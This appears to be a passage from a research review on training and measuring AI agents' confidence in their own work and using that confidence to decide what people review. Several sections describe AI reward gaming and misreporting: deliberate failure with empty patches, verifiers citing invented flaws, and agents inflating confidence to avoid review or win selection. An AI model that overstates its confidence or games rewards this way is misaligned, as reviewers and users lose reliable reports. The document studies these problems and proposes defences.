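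Calibration improved in the group rewarded for it and got worse in the control group. The improvement carried over to a memory task that neither group had trained on. The rewarded group also improved in metacognitive efficiency, a measure of discrimination that corrects for how well people do the task itself. For this measure alone, the evidence on transfer to memory was inconclusive. (*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* finds that the ability is partly shared between kinds of task and partly specific to each.)

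Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, dispute that the training caused the improvement. The original study gave no reward for accurate confidence in the first session, so the later rise in confidence could have been a response to the incentive. The rating scale also changed meaning, because the reward treated the lowest rating as a 0% chance of being right, although a guess between two images has a 50% chance. At 75% accuracy, someone could raise their average score from 0.64 to 0.81 points by always answering 3 instead of always answering 2, without distinguishing between trials.

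Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection with simulations showing that a general rise in confidence would improve calibration but not efficiency. Rouy and colleagues reply that using fewer of the ratings could make people more consistent and so raise measured efficiency. In their reanalysis of the original data, the rewarded group's advantage in efficiency appeared abruptly between the baseline and the first training session. From then on, the two groups' changes did not differ significantly.

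They then repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a scale from 50% to 100%. Efficiency did not improve relative to the original control group, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. The replication ended after only 18 people under its planned stopping rule, so its result weakens the original claim but does not settle the question.

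### Forecasters, students and programmers

The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for both rain and temperature. Kelly and Mandel also describe racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as well calibrated, and note that all three groups get timely feedback. These examples don't show that feedback alone made them well calibrated, since people who judge badly may leave these occupations.

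Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence because organisers can assign training at random. In the geopolitical tournaments that Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran for the US intelligence community, forecasters who received less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6–11% better than untrained ones. The training taught people how to reason about probabilities and avoid common errors, so the gain didn't come only from better calibration. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. The more challenging training took under 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy.

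Seeing past results is not always enough to make people's predictions accurate. Foster, Was and colleagues (2017), in *Even after Thirteen Class Exams, Students Are Still Overconfident*, suggest that students make too little use of what they know about their past results. Ordinary grades also reward students for knowing the material, not for predicting their grade. Liu and Wang, in *The Malleability of Motivated Beliefs*, found that students remembered their past scores as better than they were, yet the same students accurately estimated their entrance exam scores when they had to choose schools. Whether wishful thinking distorts a judgement may therefore depend on what the person will use that judgement for.

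Programmers estimating their own work are the closest human counterpart to a coding agent. Gruschke and Jørgensen (2008) had five student developers and ten professionals complete a series of programming tasks. Before each task, the developers estimated the effort it would take and how uncertain that estimate was. Right after each task, they compared the estimate with the actual effort. Most began overconfident and stayed overconfident despite this feedback. Improvement seemed to require an explicit method for judging uncertainty instead of intuition. The study was small, and it tested estimates of how long the work would take, not whether the code would be correct.

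Sieck and Arkes also found that the form of feedback matters. Their participants predicted the views of possible jurors and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but rarely did. Neither seeing the outcomes nor ordinary calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. More elaborate calibration feedback did, and it also made them rely more on the equation.

### The Kruger–Dunning finding

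In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic overestimated themselves the most. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognising a bad answer takes the same skill as producing a good one. If that applies to coding agents, the weakest agents would also be the worst at recognising their own bad patches.

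Regression to the mean produces some of this pattern. Suppose that half the variation in test scores is luck and everyone knows their own skill exactly. The bottom quarter on the test would include many people who were unlucky. They would average about the 12th percentile on the test but correctly place their skill at about the 24th, so they would look overconfident by 12 percentile points. The top quarter would look underconfident by the same amount.

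That leaves much of the 50-point gap unexplained. Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that regression, combined with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, could account for the pattern. If everyone placed themselves at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate by about 52 points and the top quarter would underestimate by about 23. Nobody would then have any insight into their own rank, and weak performers would be no worse at judging themselves than anyone else.

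*Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* (2023) shows that students can keep overpredicting their grades. A fixed habit of expecting a good grade can explain this, but bad luck on one exam can't.

Measuring an agent's confidence only on its failures requires similar care. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives 100 patches a 0.7 chance each, about 30 will fail, and it will look overconfident by 70 percentage points on those 30. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this kind of error by sorting their questions into easy and hard before anyone answered them, based on how far apart the two quantities in each question were. People were still overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

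### Which conditions hidden tests meet

Calibration training tends to work best when people judge many cases, get quick and clear feedback, and are scored on the probabilities they give. Hidden tests can easily provide many cases and quick, clear feedback, except where the tests contain errors.

| Condition | Weather forecasting | Ordinary exams | Agents trained with hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
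| Many cases | Daily forecasts | A few per course | Thousands of attempts |
| Quick results | Within a day or so | After marking | After the attempt ends |
| Clear results | Yes | Yes | Pass or fail, but tests can be wrong |
| Score for the probability | Yes | Usually not | Only if the developer adds one |

The last condition matters because people also respond to other incentives. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of over 2,000 real intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence. Related work found it was most pronounced among analysts under heavy pressure to account for their judgements. An agent rewarded only for passing tests has no comparable reason to understate its confidence.

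Feedback also matters when several judgements depend on the same uncertain fact. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who know all previous outcomes should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that knowledge, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. The result covers sets of events whose order doesn't matter. Suppose an agent gives ten patches a 0.7 chance each, and all ten rely on the same guess about how a library behaves. They will all pass or all fail, so the agent will look badly calibrated even if 0.7 was reasonable. After learning that the first patch failed, it could lower its estimate for the other nine. But once the agent is in use, it may have no hidden tests to reveal the failure.

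### Where the comparison fails

Someone who sees the calibration graph can conclude "I'm too sure of myself" and answer the next question differently, which would explain why one session of 200 questions was nearly enough. Reinforcement learning instead changes a model in small steps, and Hathidara's agent went through 2,880 attempts. This slower process could teach the model signs of failure that nobody would think to put into a rule, but it can also change how the model does its work, whereas a person who becomes less sure about geography doesn't usually get worse at it.

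Models can also learn from results in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, and may then behave more like people. In Barkan's contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after its failures but no better at telling which contracts it could complete. The calibration graph had much the same effect on Stone and Opel's students.

People in these studies also have less opportunity than AI agents to make their own predictions come true. A weather forecaster can't affect whether it rains. Quiz participants can answer wrongly on purpose, but guaranteeing a wrong answer to a two-choice question is as hard as guaranteeing a right one, because both require knowing the right answer. A coding agent can guarantee failure by submitting an empty patch, even if it doesn't know how to solve the task. Human experiments with two-choice questions can therefore show that people learn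 to state better probabilities, but they provide almost no evidence about deliberate failure.

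## Whether calibration carries over to open-ended tasks

Much of the work people give agents has no hidden tests. A user might ask for a new design for Open Library's search page, a plan for moving its data to another server, or a proposal for a research project. No program can mark these as right or wrong, and the user may discover a mistake months later or never. An accurate warning would be more useful here than on a bug fix, where tests might have caught the mistake. But the training described so far needs a label for every attempt. The developer can train on tasks that have tests and hope that the calibration carries over to tasks that don't, or find a substitute for the tests.

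How far calibration has to carry over depends on how the new task differs from the training tasks. If an agent learns on Python bugs and then works on databases, only the subject is new, and tests can still show whether its confidence was accurate. A new format is a larger change. An agent trained to give one confidence for a short answer may have to give many in a long report, though the facts in the report can still be checked. Research proposals are harder because competent reviewers disagree about them. A 70% chance that a proposal is good has no clear meaning until the developer names an event that could settle it, such as approval by a randomly chosen reviewer.

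### Reasons for and against transfer

Calibration could carry over to open-ended tasks if models have a general internal signal of error. Training on tasks with tests might then teach a model to report that signal wherever it exists. Two results provide some evidence for this. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, a model trained only on trivia to predict which questions it could answer also did better than chance at predicting its success on Python functions. RLCR improved both calibration and ranking on unfamiliar short-answer datasets.

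But the training reward also goes up when a model just learns how often it succeeds on the training tasks. Suppose an agent passes 40% of its training tasks and learns to state 0.4 every time. If it also succeeds on 40% of a new set of tasks, its calibration error is zero and the transfer looks perfect, but if it succeeds on 80% of them, the error is 0.4. The RLCR model showed signs of this problem: it was overconfident on obscure facts and underconfident on common-sense questions. Yax and colleagues found that a model can also learn to base its confidence on how consistent its answers are, which fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

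Other evidence is mixed. Hathidara found an improvement in a second game environment but could not attribute it to the confidence reward. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others.

### Proofs without an answer key

Experts can usually agree on whether a mathematical proof is valid, even though it has no final number to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek used expert grades to help train a model to write proofs and grade them. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to describe the flaws in a proof and predict its grade.

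The verifier could get full reward by predicting the right grade for a bad proof while citing flaws that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to score whether the flaws cited by the verifier are real and justify the grade. When they added this score to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its criticism, as scored by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

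The proof writer had the familiar problem of overconfidence. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward for a response in the right format became

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the model gives itself, and m is the score for its written self-criticism, based on the second checker's standards. If the self-criticism gets full marks, the rewards are:

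| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under these weights, a model gains nothing by failing deliberately. A worthless proof with an honest grade of 0 scores 0.24. If an attempt has a probability p of being complete and is otherwise fatally flawed, a model that always grades itself 0 still scores 0.24 + 0.52p on average.

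However, the self-grade isn't a probability, because the formula uses the absolute error, which favours extreme answers. If a proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed, the model does best by calling it complete, just as it would if the chance were 99%. Using squared error and letting the model choose any number would work better for a user who needs to distinguish those two cases.

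The self-grades helped the model choose among its own proofs. On 31 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the model wrote 32 proofs of each, revising them after its own criticism. The proofs it graded highest scored much better than its average proof. In a far larger search, the same model wrote and checked candidate proofs, and it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human scored 90.

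Mathematicians graded the competition proofs, so those results are reliable. The evidence for self-assessment is weaker because the comparison on the shortlisted problems relied on the researchers' own verifier. A model trained to predict that verifier will score well when the same verifier does the grading, just as a coding agent can be perfectly calibrated to a faulty test suite. All of these tests involved proofs, so they don't show whether a model that learns to criticise its proofs will criticise a database plan equally well.

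Labels from models are less reliable when the work is hard to judge. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three models make five judgements of each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. It grouped the proofs by source, method and writer, had people check samples from 30 groups, and rejected 12. In the rest, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. The work took under 100 hours instead of an estimated 1,200. But the unanimity rule removes the proofs that are hardest to judge, so an agent trained on what remains gets little practice with the cases where a user would most want to know how uncertain it is.

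### A confidence for every sentence

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so one confidence for the whole answer isn't much help. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two open-weight models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with web pages or Wikipedia and gives it a factuality score f between 0 and 1. With the stated confidence c also rescaled to that range, the reward is based on the average over all sentences of

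f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

which is highest when c equals f. On its own, this would give full reward to an answer made of obvious falsehoods, each with a confidence of 0. The researchers added rewards for informative answers, and the trained models' answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before.

Training used only WildHallucinations, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations. The tests included two other sets, one of biographies and one called PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B when it rated sentences in a fixed text. Rank correlation measures how well the confidences order the sentences by factuality, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect order.

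| Training | ECE, training topics | ECE, biographies | ECE, PopQA | Rank correlation, training topics | Rank correlation, biographies | Rank correlation, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Imitating correct ratings | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that calibration can carry over to new subjects. The untrained model's confidence was almost unrelated to whether a sentence was true, yet its calibration error was small on the training topics and large on the other two sets, probably because it rated nearly every sentence highly and more of the sentences in those sets were false. A model that had learned only the base rate of the training topics should have been similarly miscalibrated on the other two sets. The model trained with reinforcement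 learning wasn't, so it must have adjusted its confidence to the sentences or at least to the topics. Part of its success may come from recognising obscure people and places rather than individual false sentences.

Calibration also carried over to short answers. On TriviaQA, the trained models came close to *Rewarding Doubt*, which scores short answers with a logarithmic rule, though they were trained only on long answers.

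In the reinforcement learning runs, the fact-checker was a copy of the model that read evidence the writer didn't have. A developer may therefore not need a stronger model to produce labels, as long as documents exist that settle each claim. Such documents exist for a biography, but not for a claim such as "this layout will be easier to use".

### Rubrics and delayed results

Where no document settles the question, a developer can have a model score the work against a rubric, which is a fixed list of things to look for, or wait to see what happens to the work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. It trains a critic, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that reads the record of an agent's work and predicts whether the work succeeds. The critic doesn't use the agent's stated confidence,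 but it too has to learn from tests and then judge work that has none.

The researchers divided real conversations between users and agents into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's claim that it had finished. OpenAI's o3 model marked each segment for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the user, testing too little, or the user asking to undo the change. For a small share of the segments, they could also find out what had happened to the code. About 6% had a record of whether the project accepted the pull request, and 4% had a measure called code survival:

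survival = lines the agent wrote that remain in the accepted version / all lines the agent wrote

If the agent writes 40 lines and a reviewer replaces 10 before accepting the change, survival is 0.75.

The table gives the AUROC on real work for critics with different training.

| Training | Predicting acceptance | Predicting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs with test results | 0.48 | 0.45 |
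| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and rubrics | 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 or 0.69 |

The critic trained only on benchmark runs did no better than chance on real work. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such failures to the messiness of real use, where goals change during a session and success depends on whether the code survives review. A shortage of data probably isn't the main reason, since the benchmark supplied about 4,200 labelled runs and adding a similar number of survival labels was enough to reach 0.65.

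The critic was also poor on benchmarks, so this result doesn't show that a good benchmark critic fails on real work. Its AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.59. When it chose among eight attempts at the same task, 45.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. It had apparently learned something about which tasks were easy, but nothing that helped it pick good attempts.

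The 0.69 also calls for some caution because it is the best result from three ways of turning survival into a training target when rubrics are included. That method counted a segment as a success only if every line survived, and the other two barely beat chance. The rubrics had a clearer benefit on the benchmark, where the same critic chose a correct attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a critic trained on survival without rubrics. The critic with rubrics also worked with different agents, improving the choice among four attempts by each agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the critic without rubrics improved the choice for Sonnet but made it worse for Opus.

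A developer could ask an agent for the probability that all the lines it wrote will remain after review, then check that estimate against whether they do. The outcome is a noisy label, because a reviewer may rewrite good code as a matter of taste or keep bad code that nobody examined. The developer would also have to hide the estimate from the reviewer, since a low number could prompt the reviewer to rewrite code they would otherwise have kept.

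Forecasting questions provide delayed outcomes on many more subjects. The developer asks the model about events that happened after its training data ends, such as an election or a company's results, and scores the stated probability against what occurred. The outcomes are clear, and the model can't cause them. But practice at forecasting may do little to help a model judge its own work, because predicting an election uses knowledge of the world, while judging a page design requires the model to find weaknesses in something it has just made.

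Delayed outcomes can also measure the wrong thing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities. But training models on similarity to later papers would reward them for predicting what becomes popular and penalise them for good ideas that nobody else had.

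### Work that experts disagree about

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Models then had to say which of two proposals a researcher had preferred.

The researchers' first judgements were almost useless as labels. One researcher's preference predicted another's only 53% of the time, so even a perfect imitation of one researcher would predict another's preferences barely better than chance. Recordings of the discussions showed that some disagreements came from misreading. More often, the researchers had different expectations about whether a technique would work, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

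Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only judgements that a researcher had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals with a gap of at least two points out of five. They estimate human accuracy on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%.

The models scored between 41% and 60%, and only the best, Claude Fable 5, was narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. Still, there is little sign that general progress has improved this skill.

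Some of the failure comes from the models misunderstanding the task. Each proposal answered a prompt, such as a question about how to anticipate new attacks. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

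A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* asked whether the comparison was fair, since the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and the models could not. That difference may explain some of the gap between 60% and 77%, but the problem for self-assessment remains. An agent that can't tell which of two proposals researchers would prefer has little basis for telling which of its own proposals they would reject, so a calibration reward could teach it only the average approval rate.

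Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, which another agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the estimated advantage ranges from 1.15 to 4.4 times. Unlike the models in *TASTE*, these received measured results before choosing their next step. For some open-ended work, then, an agent could improve its self-assessment by running a small trial, such as building part of the new search page and watching people use it.

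### What a decisive experiment would measure

No published study appears to show whether rewarding a coding agent for accurately predicting its success on tasks with hidden tests also makes its predictions more accurate on work without tests. An experiment would need to train two agents on the same hidden-test tasks and reward only one of them for accurate confidence. Both agents would then state their confidence in new work whose success rates differ widely from those in training.

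Suppose an agent succeeded on 40% of its training tasks, and it succeeds on 20% of one set of new tasks and 80% of another. Before the confidence training, its average stated confidence was 0.7 on the first set and 0.8 on the second. Its averages on the same sets after training would show what it had learned.

| What the agent learned | Average confidence, 20% set | Average confidence, 80% set | AUROC across tasks | AUROC among attempts at the same task |
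|---|---|---|---|---|
| To state the training base rate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| To lower every estimate by 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| To recognise hard tasks | 0.2 | 0.8 | Higher | Unchanged |
| To recognise its own bad work | 0.2 | 0.8 | Higher | Higher |

The researchers shouldn't rescale the confidences to fit the new tasks before measuring calibration. Rescaling requires labels, which a user with open-ended work doesn't have. Reusing a rescaling curve from another kind of task can make calibration much worse, as Spiess and colleagues found when they applied a curve from line completion to function writing.

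For disputed work, several reviewers who haven't seen the agent's confidence should judge each piece. If a share f of reviewers would approve it, and the agent states a probability q that a randomly chosen reviewer will, the average squared error is

(q − f)² + f(1 − f)

Only the first term measures the agent's mistake. If 60% of reviewers would approve a proposal, even the ideal stated probability, 0.6, has an expected squared error of 0.24, while a stated probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.33. If a study reports only the total, readers can't tell disagreement among the reviewers from bad judgement by the agent.

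Collecting human labels would take the most effort. The reviewing sessions for *TASTE* took about 90 researcher-hours and produced 92 usable pairs. Reducing the uncertainty from ten points to three would take about 1,000 pairs, or nearly 1,000 hours at the same rate.

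## Using an agent's confidence to decide what people review

People can judge work that has no tests, but they can't check everything an agent produces. If the agent's confidence is accurate, a team can use it to choose which work to check.

### The review threshold

Suppose that reviewing a patch costs c, mostly in a programmer's time, and that a failure nobody catches costs L more than one caught in review. If the agent states a confidence q, accepting the patch unseen loses (1 − q)L on average. If review always catches failures, the team should review whenever

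(1 − q)L > c, which means q < 1 − c/L

With c = $40 and L = $400, the threshold is 0.9. A team that receives 100 patches with a stated confidence of 0.95 therefore accepts them all. It expects five failures and a loss of $2,000, half the cost of reviewing them. But if such patches succeed only 70% of the time, 30 of them fail and the loss is $12,000. The team would have saved $8,000 by reviewing every patch.

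Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only a share d of the failures, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL). At d = 0.5, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8 because each review prevents less damage. At d = 0.1 or lower, review isn't worthwhile at any confidence level.

A low value of d is realistic. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about how a piece of code behaves. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. If patch reviewers had the same accuracy, and each false alarm caused $100 of needless rework, the threshold would be about 0.70. Reviewing the overconfident agent's 100 patches would then cost $11,940 in total, almost as much as accepting them all without review. Judging assertions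 isn't the same as reviewing patches, but a team should measure its reviewers' accuracy as well as its agent's.

### Risk–coverage curves

The threshold determines which patches people review, but how much review a team can save depends on discrimination. A risk–coverage curve shows this. The analyst accepts patches in order of the agent's confidence, highest first, and plots risk, the share of accepted patches that fail, against coverage, the share of all patches accepted so far.

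Each agent in the table writes 100 patches, 70 of which pass. All three agents are perfectly calibrated. The costs are the same as before, and reviewers catch every failure they review.

| Stated confidence | Accepted unseen | Failures among them | Reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every patch | 0 | 0 | 100 | $4,000 |
| 0.96 for 50 patches, 0.44 for the other 50 | 50 | 2 | 50 | $2,800 |
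| 1 for 70 patches, 0 for the other 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | $1,200 |

The first agent's risk is 30% at every level of coverage, so its confidence saves no reviews. The second agent's risk stays at 4% up to a coverage of 50% and then climbs to 30%. The third agent's risk is zero up to a coverage of 70%.

Platt scaling keeps the patches in the same order of confidence, so it only helps the team decide how many to review. If the team has time for a fixed number of reviews and every failure is equally harmful, it can review the least confident patches, and calibration hardly matters.

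Current coding agents have nearly flat curves because their confidence barely separates good patches from bad ones. Training improved the curve for Hathidara's household agent. The tenth of early steps where it was most confident led to success 56–66% of the time, compared with a base rate of 20%. At a threshold of 0.9, all of those attempts would still need review.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

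A team that doesn't trust the stated numbers can set the threshold from past results instead. In conformal risk control, it takes n held-out tasks with known outcomes and, for each possible threshold, counts the failures k that the threshold would have accepted. It then uses the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the error budget, and the added 1 allows for the next task being a failure. With 99 held-out tasks and a budget of 5%, the threshold can let through at most four failures. On average over possible sets of held-out tasks, at most 5% of new tasks will be accepted and wrong. This holds no matter how badly calibrated the agent is, but if its confidence ranks successes and failures poorly, little work will score above the threshold.

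The budget covers all tasks, not just the accepted ones. If the agent's confidence clears the threshold on only 10 of 100 tasks, half of those 10 could fail without exceeding a 5% budget. To limit the failure rate among accepted work, the team needs a statistical upper bound on that rate. If 29 accepted patches all pass, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such patches fail. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 passes with no failures. The team also needs more data if it tries several thresholds and picks the best, because one of them may look safe by luck.

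*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such bounds to an agent that solves programming-contest problems. The agent accepts programs based on tests instead of stated confidence, but the mathematics is the same. It first runs its program on the problem's public tests. It then generates up to 32 more inputs and runs 16 slow, simple programs on them, keeping an output as the expected one if at least nine of those programs agree on it. It accepts a program that passes both sets of tests.

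The paper's general method chooses the loosest acceptance threshold whose upper bound on accepted failures is within the budget, and accepts nothing if no threshold qualifies. In the experiments, the researchers used one fixed rule, so they had no threshold to tune. They calculated the bounds using 166 problems and tested the agent on 167 others.

The paper also examines 117 programs that had passed the public tests, 51 of which were wrong. The generated tests rejected 40 of the wrong programs but passed the other 11 along with 47 correct ones, so 19% of those that passed were wrong. The paper sets an error budget of 10%, and with these results the general method would accept nothing. The paper instead reports a much weaker guarantee, that the agent has at least a 25% chance of accepting a correct program within five attempts without first accepting a wrong one.

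Guaranteeing a limit on errors can mean sending people many questions that the system would have answered correctly. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a question-answering system that either acts or passes the question to a person. With a 10% error budget, it passed every question to a person. With a 30% budget, it acted on 64–97% of questions in three of the datasets, with an observed error rate of only 3–4%. The bounds were so cautious that the budget was a poor guide to the actual error rate.

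All these guarantees assume that new tasks resemble the held-out ones. Suppose 90% of an agent's accepted patches are routine fixes with a 2% failure rate, and 10% are database changes with a 30% failure rate. The overall failure rate is 4.8%, within a 5% limit. If database changes later make up half of the accepted patches, the rate rises to 16% with the same agent and threshold. Wang and colleagues calibrated their agent on problems from early 2025 and tested it on problems from the following quarter, a mild change. They then used it on a different collection of contest problems, where the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

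### Auditing accepted work

To notice such a change, a team should also audit some accepted patches at random, because ordinary review provides results only for patches below the threshold.

A small audit can detect serious overconfidence. Suppose the team checks 20 of the 100 patches rated at 0.95 and raises an alarm if three or more fail. If the patches really succeed 70% of the time, the team will raise the alarm about 96% of the time. If the stated confidence is accurate, it will raise a false alarm about 8% of the time. The audit costs $800 and could reveal a $12,000 loss. Weak reviewers would miss some of these failures too.

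The audit can also sample separately from each confidence level. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Drawing 200 questions at random would give a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Sampling from each confidence level in proportion to its size reduced the error slightly, to 2.5 points, but taking the same number of questions from each level raised it to 4.6.

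### Agents that learn to sound sure

Review may also lower an agent's reward. Its developer might penalise patches that take up a reviewer's time, or count every unreviewed patch as a success. The agent then gains by stating a confidence just above the threshold.

A Brier reward does little to prevent this. Overstating confidence by d costs the agent only d² on average, so with a calibration weight of k, exaggerating pays whenever

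benefit of avoiding review > k × d²

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for agents whose confidence determines whether a system selects their work. At a weight of 1, an agent with an 85% chance of success loses only 0.0025 by stating 0.9. If avoiding review is worth 0.1, the agent does better by stating 0.9 whenever its true chance of success exceeds about 58%.

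Agents exaggerate their confidence to get selected, even without any training. In the experiments, six agents contributed to each task, and the system used the two contributions with the highest confidence. When the prompt rewarded selection, agents raised their confidence by 0.22 on average, and 96% of those that could gain a place by exaggerating crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier reward reduced the average increase to 0.07, but 52% of those that could gain a place still crossed the cutoff.

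Zhou and colleagues' remedy is mainly to subtract from each agent's reward whatever the agent gains by being selected, and to score confidence through random audits that include unselected work. The chance of an audit can't depend on the stated confidence. If the system audits one contribution in 20, it multiplies the audited score by 20 to compensate, which makes individual rewards more variable.

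The researchers tested these rewards with a tool that showed agents the expected payoff of each possible statement. With the Brier reward alone, 75% crossed the cutoff. Subtracting the benefit of selection lowered this to 2%, and also penalizing agents for displacing others' work lowered it to 0.8%. This remedy works only if the developer knows exactly what selection is worth to the agent, since any leftover benefit would again reward exaggeration near the cutoff. For code review, it is simpler to keep the agent's reward independent of whether anyone reviewed the patch.

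### Reviewers who relax

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested confidence-based review with raters recruited online (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). An AI model judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed. The raters judged the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower.

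The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people alone was right 80.6% of the time. Combining them raised accuracy to 89.3%, because people did better than the AI on the sentences it was uncertain about (71% against 60%). The researchers chose the 0.62 cutoff because it gave nearly the best result on the same data, so the gain may be slightly inflated.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence. But on sentences the AI had misjudged, people who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than people with no help. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy.

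Overconfidence makes this problem worse. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| AI's average confidence | Wrong advice followed | Gain in people's accuracy |
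|---|---|---|
| 70% (accurate) | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% | 7.2 points |

Only 26% of the people who used the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each answer. This time 74% noticed, and they followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more good advice and were no more accurate overall. Warning reviewers that an agent is miscalibrated is therefore a poor substitute for making its confidence accurate.

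People can trust AI too little as well as too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams with AI helpers and found that the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice. When teams had started out right, wrong advice misled them 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

Confidence-based review also fails if the reviewers aren't better than the AI on the cases they receive. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on a much wider range of questions, with GPT-5-mini and over 420 non-experts. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them. On questions about detecting deception, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Expert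 reviewers might have done better.

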